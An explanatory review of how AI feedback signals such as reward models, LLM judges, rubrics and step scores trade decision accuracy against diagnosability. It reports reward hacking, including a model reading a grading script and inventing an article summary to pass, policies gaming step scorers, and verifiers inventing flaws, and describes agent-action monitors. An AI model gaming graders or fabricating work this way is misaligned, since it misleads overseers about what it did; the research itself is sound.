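# Correct Verdicts or Explained Failures: What AI Feedback Signals Should Optimize For

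## What a feedback signal is and the two jobs it does

A feedback signal is any judgment of an AI model's behavior that people use to train, monitor or evaluate the model. Examples include a user's thumbs-up, a failed software test, a score out of ten from another language model, and a page of written criticism. Developers depend on these signals because nobody can write a program that defines what makes a medical answer helpful or a summary fair. But people can often recognize a good answer, and a second model can often imitate their judgment.

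Developers want a feedback signal to give the right verdict, which may be a score, a preference between two answers, or a pass or fail. When the verdict is unfavorable, they also want to know what went wrong so that they can fix it. A signal can do one of these jobs well and the other poorly. The two also compete for the same budget, because a judge that writes out its reasons costs more per answer than one that returns only a number.

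### How a judgment reaches a model

The model being trained is called the policy. It writes an output for a prompt, and a second model often scores that output. The scorer may be a judge (also called a verifier or grader), which is a language model instructed to grade, or a reward model, which is a network trained to predict which outputs people prefer. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the policy to make high-scoring outputs more likely and low-scoring outputs less likely. In the standard setup, the policy receives only the score from the judge, without anything else the judge detected in the output.

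Reward models usually start from comparisons. A rater sees two answers to the same prompt and picks one. The standard recipe, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lays it out, assumes that each answer has a hidden strength and that the raters' choices reflect those strengths with some noise. This is the Bradley-Terry model:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

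Here $x$ is the prompt, $r$ is the score the reward model assigns, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning. A one-point lead raises an answer's chance to 73%, and a three-point lead raises it to 95%. Training adjusts the network to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. Only differences between scores matter, so adding 100 to every score changes nothing, and a score of 4.2 has no meaning on its own. The formula uses raters' choices but not their reasons, so a rater who prefers an answer for its accuracy contributes the same data point as one who prefers it for its confident tone.

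A rubric offers another way to get a score. It is a list of criteria, usually weighted, against which a judge checks an output one by one. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, compute the reward as a weighted sum:

$$r(x,\hat{y}) = \frac{\sum_{j} w_j \, c_j(x,\hat{y})}{\sum_{j} w_j}$$

The term $c_j$ is 1 if the output $\hat{y}$ meets criterion $j$ and 0 otherwise, and $w_j$ is the weight of that criterion. An aggregation is any rule that turns several criterion verdicts into one score, and this formula is the simplest useful one. If the rubric has only one criterion, "matches the known correct answer", the formula becomes the pass-or-fail reward that developers use for mathematics and code. Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single rating from 1 to 10, which leaves the weighting to the judge.

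Many developers then turn scores into changes in the policy with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The policy writes a group of answers to one prompt, and the algorithm subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score and divides by the group's standard deviation. The algorithm then makes answers that scored above the average more likely and those that scored below it less likely. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026) point out two consequences in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*. The algorithm applies the same number to every token (roughly, every word) of an answer, whether the passage is good or bad. The policy also learns nothing from a group whose answers all get the same score.

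### Decision reliability and diagnosability

Decision reliability is how often the verdict matches the one a trusted, better-informed judge would give, including under optimization pressure. Optimization pressure matters because a judge may agree with experts on a sample of ordinary answers but agree with them far less once a policy has been trained for thousands of steps to get favorable verdicts from that judge.

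In educational testing theory, "reliability" means consistency, which is easy to confuse with decision reliability. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, had Claude Haiku 4.5 mark short science answers against ten-item checklists for which the correct marks were known. A standard consistency coefficient was 0.5223 on the judge's marks and 0.5231 on the correct marks, even though the judge got 4.72% of the items wrong. The near-match was partly a coincidence, because the judge's errors clustered in a way that raised the coefficient. But the coefficient depends on both the judge and the set of answers, and it cannot separate their effects. In simulations with a fixed error rate, Zhu moved it from 0.01 to 0.68 just by changing how widely the answers varied in quality. Finding the judge's error rate required a comparison with trusted marks, as measuring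 decision reliability always does.

Diagnosability is how well the signal lets someone find what failed, where, and what to change. Researchers have no settled word for it. *SymDiag* (2026), on checking mathematical reasoning, uses the term "failure diagnosis" and argues that a grade on the final answer alone cannot locate the error in a derivation of many steps. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rubrics, uses the terms interpretability, diagnostic value and fine-grained attribution, and criticizes scalar rewards for giving "little insight into why a model succeeded or failed". When a training algorithm uses the signal instead of a person, a related problem is credit assignment, which means working out which tokens were responsible for the failure.

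An invented case shows how a feedback signal can have one of the two properties without the other. Someone asks a chatbot whether she can take ibuprofen with her blood-pressure tablets. A judge checks two answers against five equally weighted criteria.

| Criterion | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Warning that ibuprofen can weaken blood-pressure drugs | yes | no |
| Advice on when to call a doctor | yes | no |
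| An alternative painkiller | yes | yes |
| Plain language | no | yes |
| Under 150 words | no | yes |
| **Score** | **0.6** | **0.6** |

The two answers get the same score, but most doctors would not rank them equally, because A is long-winded and B is dangerous. A developer who sees only the scores can't tell whether to improve the policy's medical knowledge or its prose. GRPO also treats the two answers the same. If a third answer meets all five criteria and scores 1.0, the group average rises to about 0.73. A and B are then below average by the same amount, so GRPO penalizes both equally, including the warning that A got right.

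Weighting the criteria improves the verdict much more than it helps with finding the fault, for which the score remains nearly useless. Suppose the developer gives the two safety criteria a weight of 1.0 each, the alternative painkiller 0.7, and the two style criteria 0.3 each. Answer A now scores 0.82 and answer B 0.39, which is the right order. But an answer that lacks only the warning and an answer that lacks only the advice about the doctor both score 0.70, even though they need different repairs.

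The 0.6 is scalar feedback, which is one number or label for the whole output. A column of yeses and noes is decomposed feedback, which can be given by criterion, by step, or as a written critique of what is wrong with the output. The judge in the example had decomposed feedback, but aggregating it into one score discarded the detail. Even the full column shows that the warning is missing but not why, and a policy that never learned about the drug interaction needs a different fix from one that leaves it out to save words.

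### Why an imperfect score invites gaming

Giving unequal answers the same score would matter little if the policy's outputs were fixed, but training changes them in ways that raise the score. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines its title term as behavior that satisfies the letter of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. In one of its examples, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm earned the reward by flipping the red block over instead of stacking it.

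Reward hacking is the same thing in training: the policy gets a high score without doing what the score was meant to measure. Some researchers also apply the term to finished models. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) uses "specification gaming" only for deployment, and counts an action as gaming if it scores highly and developers or users did not intend it. In one of the paper's eight settings, a model has to complete a batch of tasks, one of which has an empty description file. The prompt mentions that the grading code checks only that every task has an answer in the right format. Claude Sonnet 3.7 opened the grading script and then invented a summary of an article that did not exist. The invented summary gets the same high score as honest work would, so a person who reads only the score has no reason to look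 further.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) argues that any imperfect score has this effect because of compression. What people want from an answer has many dimensions, but the score has only one, so very different behaviors get the same score. A valid proof and a fabricated argument may both get full marks, in which case training tends to favor whichever is easier to produce. Early on, high scores and good answers go together. Strong optimization later drives the policy toward unusual outputs that the evaluator's own training data barely covered, and high scores no longer reliably indicate good answers. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

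Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, made the point exact. They call the score in use the proxy, and say that a proxy and a true reward are hackable if some pair of policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ exists for which

$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi')$$

where $J$ is the expected total reward. Their illustration is a cleaning robot in a house with three rooms, each worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy counts only the attic, cleaning the attic alone (proxy 1, true value 1) beats cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen (proxy 0, true value 2). If the proxy counts the attic and the bedroom, no such reversal is possible, so leaving something out is not always fatal.

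Skalse and colleagues prove that if policies may randomize freely and the true reward is not constant, every proxy is hackable unless it is constant or ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does. This is because expected reward is a linear function of how often the policy visits each situation and takes each action. If two nonconstant linear functions do not increase in the same direction, some change will raise one while lowering the other. The theorem shows that such a change is possible, but not how often real training finds it. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) observes that the proxies people use for complex tasks nearly always miss part of the true objective.

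Krakovna and colleagues argued that small errors in a score matter more as optimizers become more capable, because stronger optimizers find intricate exploits that weaker ones would miss. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found evidence consistent with this when they compared four pairs of open models before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning. The rate of gaming rose by 32% to 170%, though some of that rise may reflect greater competence, since the earlier models sometimes could not get far enough into the harder tasks to cheat.

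### Training, monitoring and evaluation

How much each property is worth depends on who or what receives the signal. In training, the receiver is an algorithm. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes training a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, for 10,400 steps, with 16 answers sampled for each of 32 questions at every step. That makes about 5.3 million graded answers, too many for anyone to read a critique of each. At that scale, verdicts need to take little compute and be hard to fool, so DeepSeek-AI used simple rules that compared final answers with known solutions or ran code against tests. It did not use learned reward models for reasoning tasks because it had seen policies hack them in large-scale training. The later model DeepSeek-R1 also had to handle general questions, and the company did use reward models for those, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of the second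 reinforcement learning stage, again for fear of hacking.

*Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a reward model that reasons in writing before it decides costs orders of magnitude more than one that returns a score immediately. The written reasoning does improve accuracy. The paper's larger model averaged 77.6 on three benchmarks when it answered immediately and 84.2 when it reasoned first. A developer may well pay for written reasoning in training only to get more accurate verdicts, and never read the text.

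A monitor, which reads a model's outputs, actions or reasoning to flag misbehavior, works under nearly opposite conditions, since its alarms are rare and people look at them. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a reviewer that OpenAI runs beside its coding agent. In the paper's illustrative snapshot, the agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 9,280 stay inside a restricted environment and 720 go to the reviewer. The reviewer denies seven. In four of those cases the agent finds a safer route, and in three it stops and asks the user. With three interruptions in 10,000 actions, the user has time to read an explanation and needs one to decide whether to let the agent proceed. Accuracy still comes first in one respect, because a dangerous action that the reviewer approves never reaches a human, however well the reviewer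 explains other cases.

Developers can split the work between verdicts, which take little effort to produce, and explanations, which take more. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists the layers of the company's internal system: activation probes (small detectors that read a model's internal state), a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, an automated investigation, and finally a human response.

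Evaluation before a release informs the decision to pass or fail a model and, if it fails, the weeks of repair that follow. Zhu's data are useful for both. With the pass mark set at four, five, six or seven items out of ten, the judge's pass or fail matched the correct one in 90 to 96% of cases. A team can use that figure to decide how far to trust the judge's verdicts, and the breakdown by item to reduce its errors. The judge accepted 10.4% of the items that were absent and rejected only 0.1% of those that were present, so it is too lenient. Five of the 130 checklist lines accounted for 25 of the 85 errors, and a team could start by rewriting those five.

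Researchers and developers disagree about how to build signals for these uses, and they take three positions. Some argue for perfecting the verdict, because training and release decisions depend on it and a fluent explanation of a wrong verdict does harm. Others would break the judgment into separate criteria or steps, which they expect to make the total more accurate and the fault visible. A third group would collect explanations, including the chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes before its answer), but keep them out of the reward, because a policy rewarded for its explanations may learn to write whatever scores well with the grader.

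## The case for getting the verdict right

A policy in training usually receives only the judge's score. Suppose a judge compares the two ibuprofen answers, correctly writes that B leaves out the drug interaction, and then picks B anyway because it is shorter. Training makes answers like B more likely, however good the critique was. Another judge might pick A for a bad reason, such as its length, and training would still move the policy the right way, at least on this pair. This is the argument for spending a fixed budget on making verdicts right more often, and on explanations only where they raise accuracy.

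### Rewards from checkable outcomes

The most reliable verdicts come from tasks whose results a program can check. Training on such tasks is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and *Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model* (2025) traces it to two 2024 projects, DeepSeekMath and Tulu 3. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), developers keep the training objective they use with human feedback but replace the reward model with a checker.

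In mathematics, even comparing a final answer with a known one takes care, because the same answer can be written in different ways, such as 1/2 and 0.5. The checker in the *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) extracts the answer that follows the reasoning, converts it to a standard form, and accepts it if it matches the known answer exactly. If it doesn't, a second routine tests whether they are mathematically equivalent. The Skywork team compared four such checkers, and two had higher rates of both false passes and false failures.

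Weak tests let wrong programs through, so DeepSeek-AI used a language model to write programs that generate large, awkward test inputs. DeepSeek-AI then discarded the invalid cases and kept those that exposed faults in incorrect submissions. Formal mathematics has proof checkers such as Lean, a language in which a computer can verify every step of a proof. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes an evaluation in which the model may first write informal solutions as a guide, but a proof counts only if a strict checker accepts the formal version.

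DeepSeek-R1-Zero is the best-known product of this approach. Its reward was the sum of an accuracy score and a format score. The format score required only that the reasoning appear between designated tags, and the content of the reasoning was not scored. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, nevertheless rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Its answers grew longer, and it began to recheck its work and try alternatives. DeepSeek-AI deliberately left the reasoning unconstrained because it suspected that human-defined patterns would limit what the model could discover.

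This is good evidence that verdicts alone can improve a model's method, but not that they can create one from nothing. The base model's training data already included a lot of mathematical text and code, including reasoning traces, and DeepSeek-AI suggests that reinforcement learning selected the best of what the model could already produce.

A correct verdict can also be useless for training. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of replications, points out that an accurate reward model does not necessarily train a policy well, because the same reward model can give widely varying scores to one policy's answers and nearly identical scores to another's. Even a perfect checker gives GRPO no learning signal on a problem if the policy fails every attempt at it.

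### Why DeepSeek avoided learned reward models

DeepSeek-AI avoided using learned reward models for reasoning tasks mainly because of reward hacking. It was also concerned that these models need retraining as the policy changes, which takes a lot of compute, and that they complicate the training pipeline.

DeepSeek tried process reward models, which score each step of a solution, and lists them among its unsuccessful attempts. It had trouble defining what counts as a step in general reasoning and determining whether a given step is correct, since automatic labels may be poor and human labeling does not scale. *DeepSeek-R1* also describes reward hacking as inevitable once a model scores the steps. The paper adds that these failures do not show that process reward models cannot work. It endorses one use of a language model as judge, comparing a short answer with a known correct one. This comparison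 requires little judgment, so the model being trained has little to exploit.

Developers still work this way in 2026 where they can. *DeepSeek-V4* uses rule-based verifiers and tests for tasks that are easy to verify. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists OpenAI's o1, Moonshot's Kimi k1.5 and DeepSeek-R1 as systems built around reinforcement learning for reasoning, and gives verifiable rewards as one reason the method became central. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) states that for challenging problems in mathematics, science and coding "a reward model is no longer needed".

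### More components, more exploits

Other groups' work supports DeepSeek-AI's worry about step scores. *Stop Summation* (2025) describes a training setup that subtracted a baseline, the average reward of the other answers in the group, at every step, so longer solutions were penalized more. In a simplified example with a baseline of 0.2 per step, two answers each earn a total reward of 1, but the two-step answer ends up with 0.6 and the ten-step answer with −1. The policy learned to put its whole solution into one very long step, which left no separate steps to judge.

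*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) reports a similar sequence. One policy learned to give empty or nonsensical answers that the step scorer rated highly. Another, trained with a different scorer, wrote a single step and stopped. A policy trained with a third scorer no longer gave trivial answers, but it packed its full solution into one long step. In *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025), which trained models to act in an environment, the step-level reward kept rising even after the rate of real success had peaked and begun to fall.

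These results are evidence against learned step scores more than against decomposition in general, and a single learned score can fail in the same way. Checkers can also be exploited, as when Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the grading script and invented a summary. But a rule that compares two numbers can be exploited in fewer ways than a network that grades each paragraph. *Stop Summation* added a verifiable outcome reward to the step scores as a remedy, but training still collapsed at step 365 when the researchers doubled the step rewards.

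### Recognizing quality without listing reasons

People can often tell that an answer is good without being able to say why. A reader may know which of two condolence letters is kinder but struggle to name the difference. A rubric rewards only what its author managed to put into words, while a comparison reflects whatever influenced the rater, whether the reasons were good or bad.

The closest evidence comes from models rather than people. Wu and colleagues tested their larger judge on 700 cases from JudgeBench, a hard test of factual and logical correctness, with and without written reasoning before the verdict. Reasoning helped overall, since only the reasoned verdict was right in 25.7% of cases and only the instant one in 18.1%. But in the 195 cases where the reasoned verdict was wrong, the instant verdict was right 65% of the time, about the same as its accuracy on the whole test. The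 instant verdicts evidently reflected something that the written reasoning lost.

On RM-Bench, which tests sensitivity to small differences in content, the instant verdict was right in only 35% of the cases where reasoning failed, which is worse than chance. So the argument from recognition holds for some kinds of judgment and fails for others. However, more data can make up for much of what a judge loses by not reasoning. A scalar reward model trained on 20 million annotations averaged 83.2 across three benchmarks. Wu and colleagues' reasoning judge, which started from a base model of the same size and family and was trained on 20,000 examples, averaged 84.2.

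### What a verdict costs

A scalar verdict takes one forward pass, in which the network processes the text once and writes no reasoning. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (Roitman, 2026) puts specialized one-pass models at 10 to 70 milliseconds per decision and language models that write out their answers at 500 milliseconds to 5 seconds. The slower models can cost 40 to 400 times as much per decision, though the ratio depends heavily on model size and hardware.

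Wu and colleagues measured a wider gap in time on a single system. Their larger judge took 117 milliseconds for an instant verdict and 27 seconds for a reasoned one. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training used 5.3 million verdicts. Working through them one at a time, one copy of the judge would need about a week without reasoning and four and a half years with it. Real systems run many judgments in parallel, but the ratio of roughly 230 to 1 helps explain why developers hesitate to use reasoning for every sample.

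### Explanation in the service of accuracy

*V1* (2026), a paper on self-verification, uses written reasoning only to support the verdict. Its grading prompt tells the judge to describe the checks it performed and then rate the final answer from 1 to 10, with no credit for the quality of the method. DeepSeek-AI used a similar approach to build training data for DeepSeek-R1. For some problems, a judge received the question, the reference answer and the policy's answer, wrote an analysis, and labeled the answer correct or incorrect. The company kept the correct answers and used the analysis only to help get the labels right.

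Hybrid judges buy reasoning only for the cases that seem to need it. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CAMEL*, built one on a model with 14 billion parameters. The judge sees two answers and first names the better one, A or B, in a single token. Its confidence is the gap between the log-probabilities of the two possible verdicts:

$$c(x) = \left| \log \frac{P(A \mid x)}{P(B \mid x)} \right|$$

The judge stops if $c(x)$ is at least 5, which means it gives its choice odds of about 148 to 1 or higher. Otherwise, it writes a short reflection and then a final verdict, which may overturn the first.

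In training, the judge gets +1 for a right final verdict and −1 for a wrong one, regardless of the content of its reflection. A judge could earn that reward by repeating its first verdict whenever that verdict was likely to be right. To discourage this, the researchers show every pair twice, once with the first verdict forced to A and once with it forced to B, so repeating it is wrong half the time. This step had a small effect in their own comparison, although they call it crucial. A version that trained without it and always reflected averaged 82.7, against 82.9 with it.

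Wu and colleagues' judge also starts with a single token, but it uses two measures of confidence. One is the difference between the probabilities of A and B, and the other measures how much probability goes to other tokens. The judge reasons only when both measures fall below their thresholds. The table gives average accuracy in percent on the same three benchmarks.

| Judge | Instant verdict | Reasoning when unsure | Always reasoning |
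|---|---|---|---|
| CAMEL, 14 billion parameters | 76.8 | 81.1 | 82.9 |
| Fast-Slow Thinking RM, 4 billion | 76.9 | 81.4 | 81.5 |
| Fast-Slow Thinking RM, 8 billion | 77.6 | 84.3 | 84.2 |

CAMEL's headline score of 82.9 comes from the version that always reflects. The gated version scores 81.1, still ahead of the best earlier model in the comparison, which has 70 billion parameters and scores 79.7. It also writes far less than a rival reasoning judge that averages about 900 to 1,100 tokens per verdict. The larger Fast-Slow model loses nothing by gating, but it saves only 22.5% of tokens and 27.1% of waiting time on average. On JudgeBench, where most cases are hard enough to trigger reasoning, it saves only 6.2% of tokens.

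The gate depends on the judge having low confidence when it is wrong, which was mostly the case in Wu and colleagues' tests. The judge answered 5,687 of 14,632 cases instantly and got 214 of those wrong (3.8%). Reasoning would have corrected only 64 of the 214. But the benchmarks contain fixed answers, and no policy was being optimized against the judge. A policy in training might find answers that the judge instantly and wrongly prefers, and the gate would accept those verdicts without further reasoning.

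### Right answers for the wrong reasons

The main objection to outcome rewards is that a policy can reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. Uesato and colleagues found correct answers resting on wrong steps in 2022, and DeepSeek-AI itself now raises the same objection. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) write that a model can reach a correct answer through flawed logic or lucky errors, and that models rewarded for final answers still frequently produce invalid proofs. The same models often accept wrong proofs as valid. Many theorems also have no final answer to check.

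Defenders of outcome rewards can reply that relying on luck works poorly over thousands of problems. Suppose sound reasoning reaches the right answer 90% of the time and unsound reasoning 20%, and the policy uses each equally often. The average score is then 0.55, so sound attempts score 0.35 above it on average and unsound ones 0.35 below. Training therefore favors sound reasoning, even though it also rewards every lucky guess. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) makes this claim in its title and uses a second model to look for errors in the reasoning even where the final answer is correct. The argument is weaker when guessing is easier. On yes-or-no questions, unsound reasoning succeeds about half the time, so its average score is closer to that of sound reasoning.

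The other reply is to build a better check. Shao and colleagues did this for proofs written in ordinary mathematical prose. Mathematicians scored sample proofs 1 if complete and rigorous, 0.5 if sound with minor errors or omissions, and 0 if fatally flawed. The team trained a verifier to write an analysis and predict the score, with a reward of

$$R_{\text{score}} = 1 - |s' - s|$$

where $s'$ is the predicted score and $s$ the expert's. The verifier's score then served as the reward for a model that writes proofs. With a large budget for searching and checking, the resulting system solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. The reward still reaches the policy as a number, but the number now depends on the whole argument.

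The same objection applies to the verifier, however. If it is rewarded only for its scores, it can give a flawed proof the correct low score while inventing the flaw. The team therefore trained a second model to check whether the reported problems were real, and added its rating to the verifier's reward. The average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of the scores stayed the same. The invented flaws may not have affected the verdicts, but the team also fed the verifier's analyses back to the model so that it could repair its proofs, and an invented flaw wastes a repair attempt. The improvement is less certain than it looks, because the second model supplied both the training reward and the quality ratings.

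A proof checker such as Lean avoids the regress because it accepts a proof only if every step follows. Most of what people ask of a chatbot has no such checker. Even in mathematics, checking only the final answer ignores the reasoning that led to it, and DeepSeek-R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning. DeepSeek-AI later added a reward for keeping to one language, which slightly reduced performance. For writing, *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that a dependable reward is hard to construct, and the company relied largely on human-annotated examples. For tasks that are hard to verify, *DeepSeek-V4* replaces scalar reward models with the policy itself, which acts as a judge and writes out its evaluation guided by a rubric.

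## The case for breaking the judgment into parts

Advocates of decomposed feedback would start with tasks that have no checker, for which DeepSeek-AI used a judge with a rubric. No program can test whether a hospital's discharge letter is good, but doctors can list what it must contain, and a judge can check each item. These checks also show which requirement failed, such as the missing drug warning in the ibuprofen example.

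People can also correct a list of criteria. Wolfe, in *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*, points out that developers often change their safety requirements. A reward model learns its standards from many comparisons, so after each change developers have to adjust the comparisons or collect new ones. With written criteria, they can edit a line. Suppose the developer of the medical chatbot finds that "under 150 words" penalizes careful answers. She can delete the criterion and recompute the old scores to see what changes. A reward model that has learned to favor short answers has no such criterion to delete. In both cases, a policy that has already learned to be brief needs more training.

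### Scoring each step

Process supervision gives feedback on each step of a solution, while outcome supervision gives it only on the result. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared the two on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, using a 70-billion-parameter model. It reported final-answer error, the share of problems the model gets wrong, separately from trace error, the share of right answers that rest on at least one wrong step.

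Human annotators marked the first major mistake in each solution, meaning a step that was incorrect or that the model would have to undo to reach the right answer. Steps before the mistake counted as correct and the rest as incorrect. The training set had 9,856 step labels from 1,560 solutions. The table shows some of the results. In every row, the model wrote 96 solutions per problem, and either a majority vote or a reward model picked one.

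| How the model learned | What picked the solution | Final-answer error | Trace error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards for right final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitation of human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Rewards for right final answers | Reward model trained on final answers | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitation of human solutions | Reward model trained on final answers | 14.8% | 4.4% |
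| Rewards from a model trained on final answers | The same reward model | 13.8% | 5.5% |
| Imitation, then rewards from a model trained on step labels | The same reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

With majority voting, the two kinds of training led to nearly the same number of wrong answers, but the model rewarded only for final answers used faulty reasoning much more often. A team that tracked only final answers would have rated the two models about equal. The trace error rates are noisy because annotators often disagreed. The 12.4% rate would be 2.1% if a mistake counted only when both annotators saw it, and 22.8% if one annotator was enough.

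The 5.5% result complicates the case for step labels, because neither that policy nor its reward model was trained on any. The reward model was trained only on whether final answers were right, yet its scores agreed better with human judgments of the steps than with those final-answer labels. Uesato and colleagues found this surprising and warned that it might be specific to the dataset. Their study is stronger evidence for measuring the two errors separately than for paying people to label steps.

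More recent work in formal logic found a much wider gap. *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries* (2026) compares rewarding only the final answer with also rewarding formally checked steps. On the hard questions of ProverQA, a logic benchmark, the model trained only on final answers was right 91.3% of the time, but a GPT model rated its reasoning sound only 22.0% of the time. With step rewards, accuracy was 93.0% and soundness 76.1%. On questions harder than any in training, step rewards raised accuracy from 87.0% to 91.9% and soundness from 11.9% to 56.1%.

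DeepSeek-AI objected that nobody can reliably define a step or determine whether it is correct. A formal checker answers most of that objection, but only for reasoning that the policy writes formally. In *VeriLogic* (2026), the policy explores a separate path for each possible answer and can earn rewards for a correct verdict on the path, a proof that the checker accepts, and agreement with its final answer. The paper notes that these checks do not verify every sentence of ordinary prose.

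### Checking against criteria

Rubrics extend the same idea to tasks where even the answer can't be checked. Gunjal and colleagues took about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science prompts and had language models write a rubric of 7 to 20 items for each, usually from a reference answer. Each item was essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. The paper calls it explicit aggregation when the score is a weighted sum of separate verdicts on the items, and implicit aggregation when the judge gives the whole answer a single rating.

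The researchers trained a model with 7 billion parameters on these rewards. Compared with a judge that rated answers without a rubric, implicit aggregation produced relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics by physicians, and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions. The HealthBench figure calls for some caution because GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both training and testing. The GPQA result does not depend on a judge's opinion of quality. A fixed list of generic criteria, such as "response is concise", did worse than rubrics written for each prompt.

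A smaller experiment helps separate the effect of the rubric from that of the reference answer. The researchers trained policies on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested them on 1,000 others. The policy trained with a judge that had neither aid scored 23.9%. The score rose to 31.7% with the reference answer alone, 32.0% with a rubric written without the reference answer, and 35.9% with a rubric written from it. So good reference answers alone produced most of the 12-point gain, and the rubric added about four points.

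Implicit aggregation also did better overall than explicit aggregation. This is awkward for anyone who wants to use rubrics for diagnosis, because a judge that returns one rating for the whole answer doesn't record which items failed. Gunjal and colleagues describe explicit weights as easier to interpret but hard to tune, and leave the choice to developers.

*Rubric as Reward*, a study presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, tested what happens when the reward separates a right answer from valid reasoning. It describes training a 3-billion-parameter model on logic problems under five different rewards. A program can check three of the rubric's five criteria: the final answer, the format, and the validity of each step, which the logic solver Z3 checks. The other two, whether the model used the premises and whether its reasoning was complete, require judgment.

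The rubric of machine-checkable criteria gave the highest accuracy, 51.8% on 166 hard test questions, which is 6.6 points above the baseline. That gain is only eleven questions, and chance could account for much of it. The same checks worked better as explicit criteria than as one composite reward. Models with nearly identical accuracy had quite different profiles across the five criteria, which is more useful for diagnosis. Accuracy alone would not have revealed that training improved the criteria a program could check but made the softer ones worse, which the paper calls an "optimization tax".

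*Logic-Verified GRPO* reports a similar pattern with the same base model and the same two logic datasets. Training raised accuracy by 8 to 10 points whether or not it included graded credit for steps, but step credit produced what the paper calls markedly better "epistemic calibration".

### Learning from written criticism

A critique can contain more information than a checklist because it can show where an answer went wrong and suggest a repair, but getting that information into the policy is difficult. One approach is to add the critique to the conversation, let the policy try again, and reward both attempts. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, found that this usually did little to improve first attempts, which are what most users want. On Knights and Knaves, a puzzle about who is lying, first attempts were right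 35.2% of the time after this training and 37.3% after ordinary GRPO without critiques.

They tried two ways to make the lesson last. In self-distillation, the policy writes an answer, reads a critique and writes a revision. Training then makes a good revision more likely in response to the original prompt alone, with no critique in view. The weight given to a revision $y_1$ is

$$A = R(y_1) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} R(y_0^i)$$

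where $R$ is the verdict, from 0 to 1, and the $y_0^i$ are the first attempts. Suppose one first attempt in four succeeds and every revision does. Each revision then gets a weight of 0.75. If the formula compared revisions with each other, as GRPO normally does, each would get 0, and the policy would learn nothing from critiques that worked perfectly. The alternative method, feedback modeling, trains the policy to predict the critique that its answer will receive.

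On Knights and Knaves, self-distillation raised first-attempt accuracy to 80.2% and feedback modeling raised it to 88.0%. Gains in mathematics were much smaller. On the MATH500 benchmark, GRPO reached 52.6%, self-distillation 54.8%, and feedback modeling 56.7%. Story-writing scores rose from 6.83 to 8.80 with self-distillation and to 8.40 with feedback modeling, on a ten-point scale.

The critiques came from a model with 235 billion parameters and the policy had 8 billion, so the critic may have passed on knowledge that the policy lacked. Self-distillation did worse when Song and colleagues replaced each critique with a statement that the previous answer was correct or incorrect, so the content of the critiques mattered. But this test cannot distinguish a useful diagnosis from a hint that gives away the solution.

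Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, did without the larger model. In their method, SDPO, the policy acts as its own teacher. It answers a question, receives feedback such as an error message, and then recomputes how likely each token of its own answer would have been if it had known the feedback from the start. Each token gets its own number:

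$$A_t = \log \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, f, y_{<t})}{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

Here $x$ is the question, $f$ the feedback, $y_t$ the token and $y_{<t}$ the tokens before it. The number is positive for tokens that look better in hindsight and negative for those that look worse. In one example, the policy writes a function that lists the numbers from 1 to $n$, and the feedback is "Don't include n." The few tokens that set the end of the range get negative numbers, and the rest of the code is barely affected.

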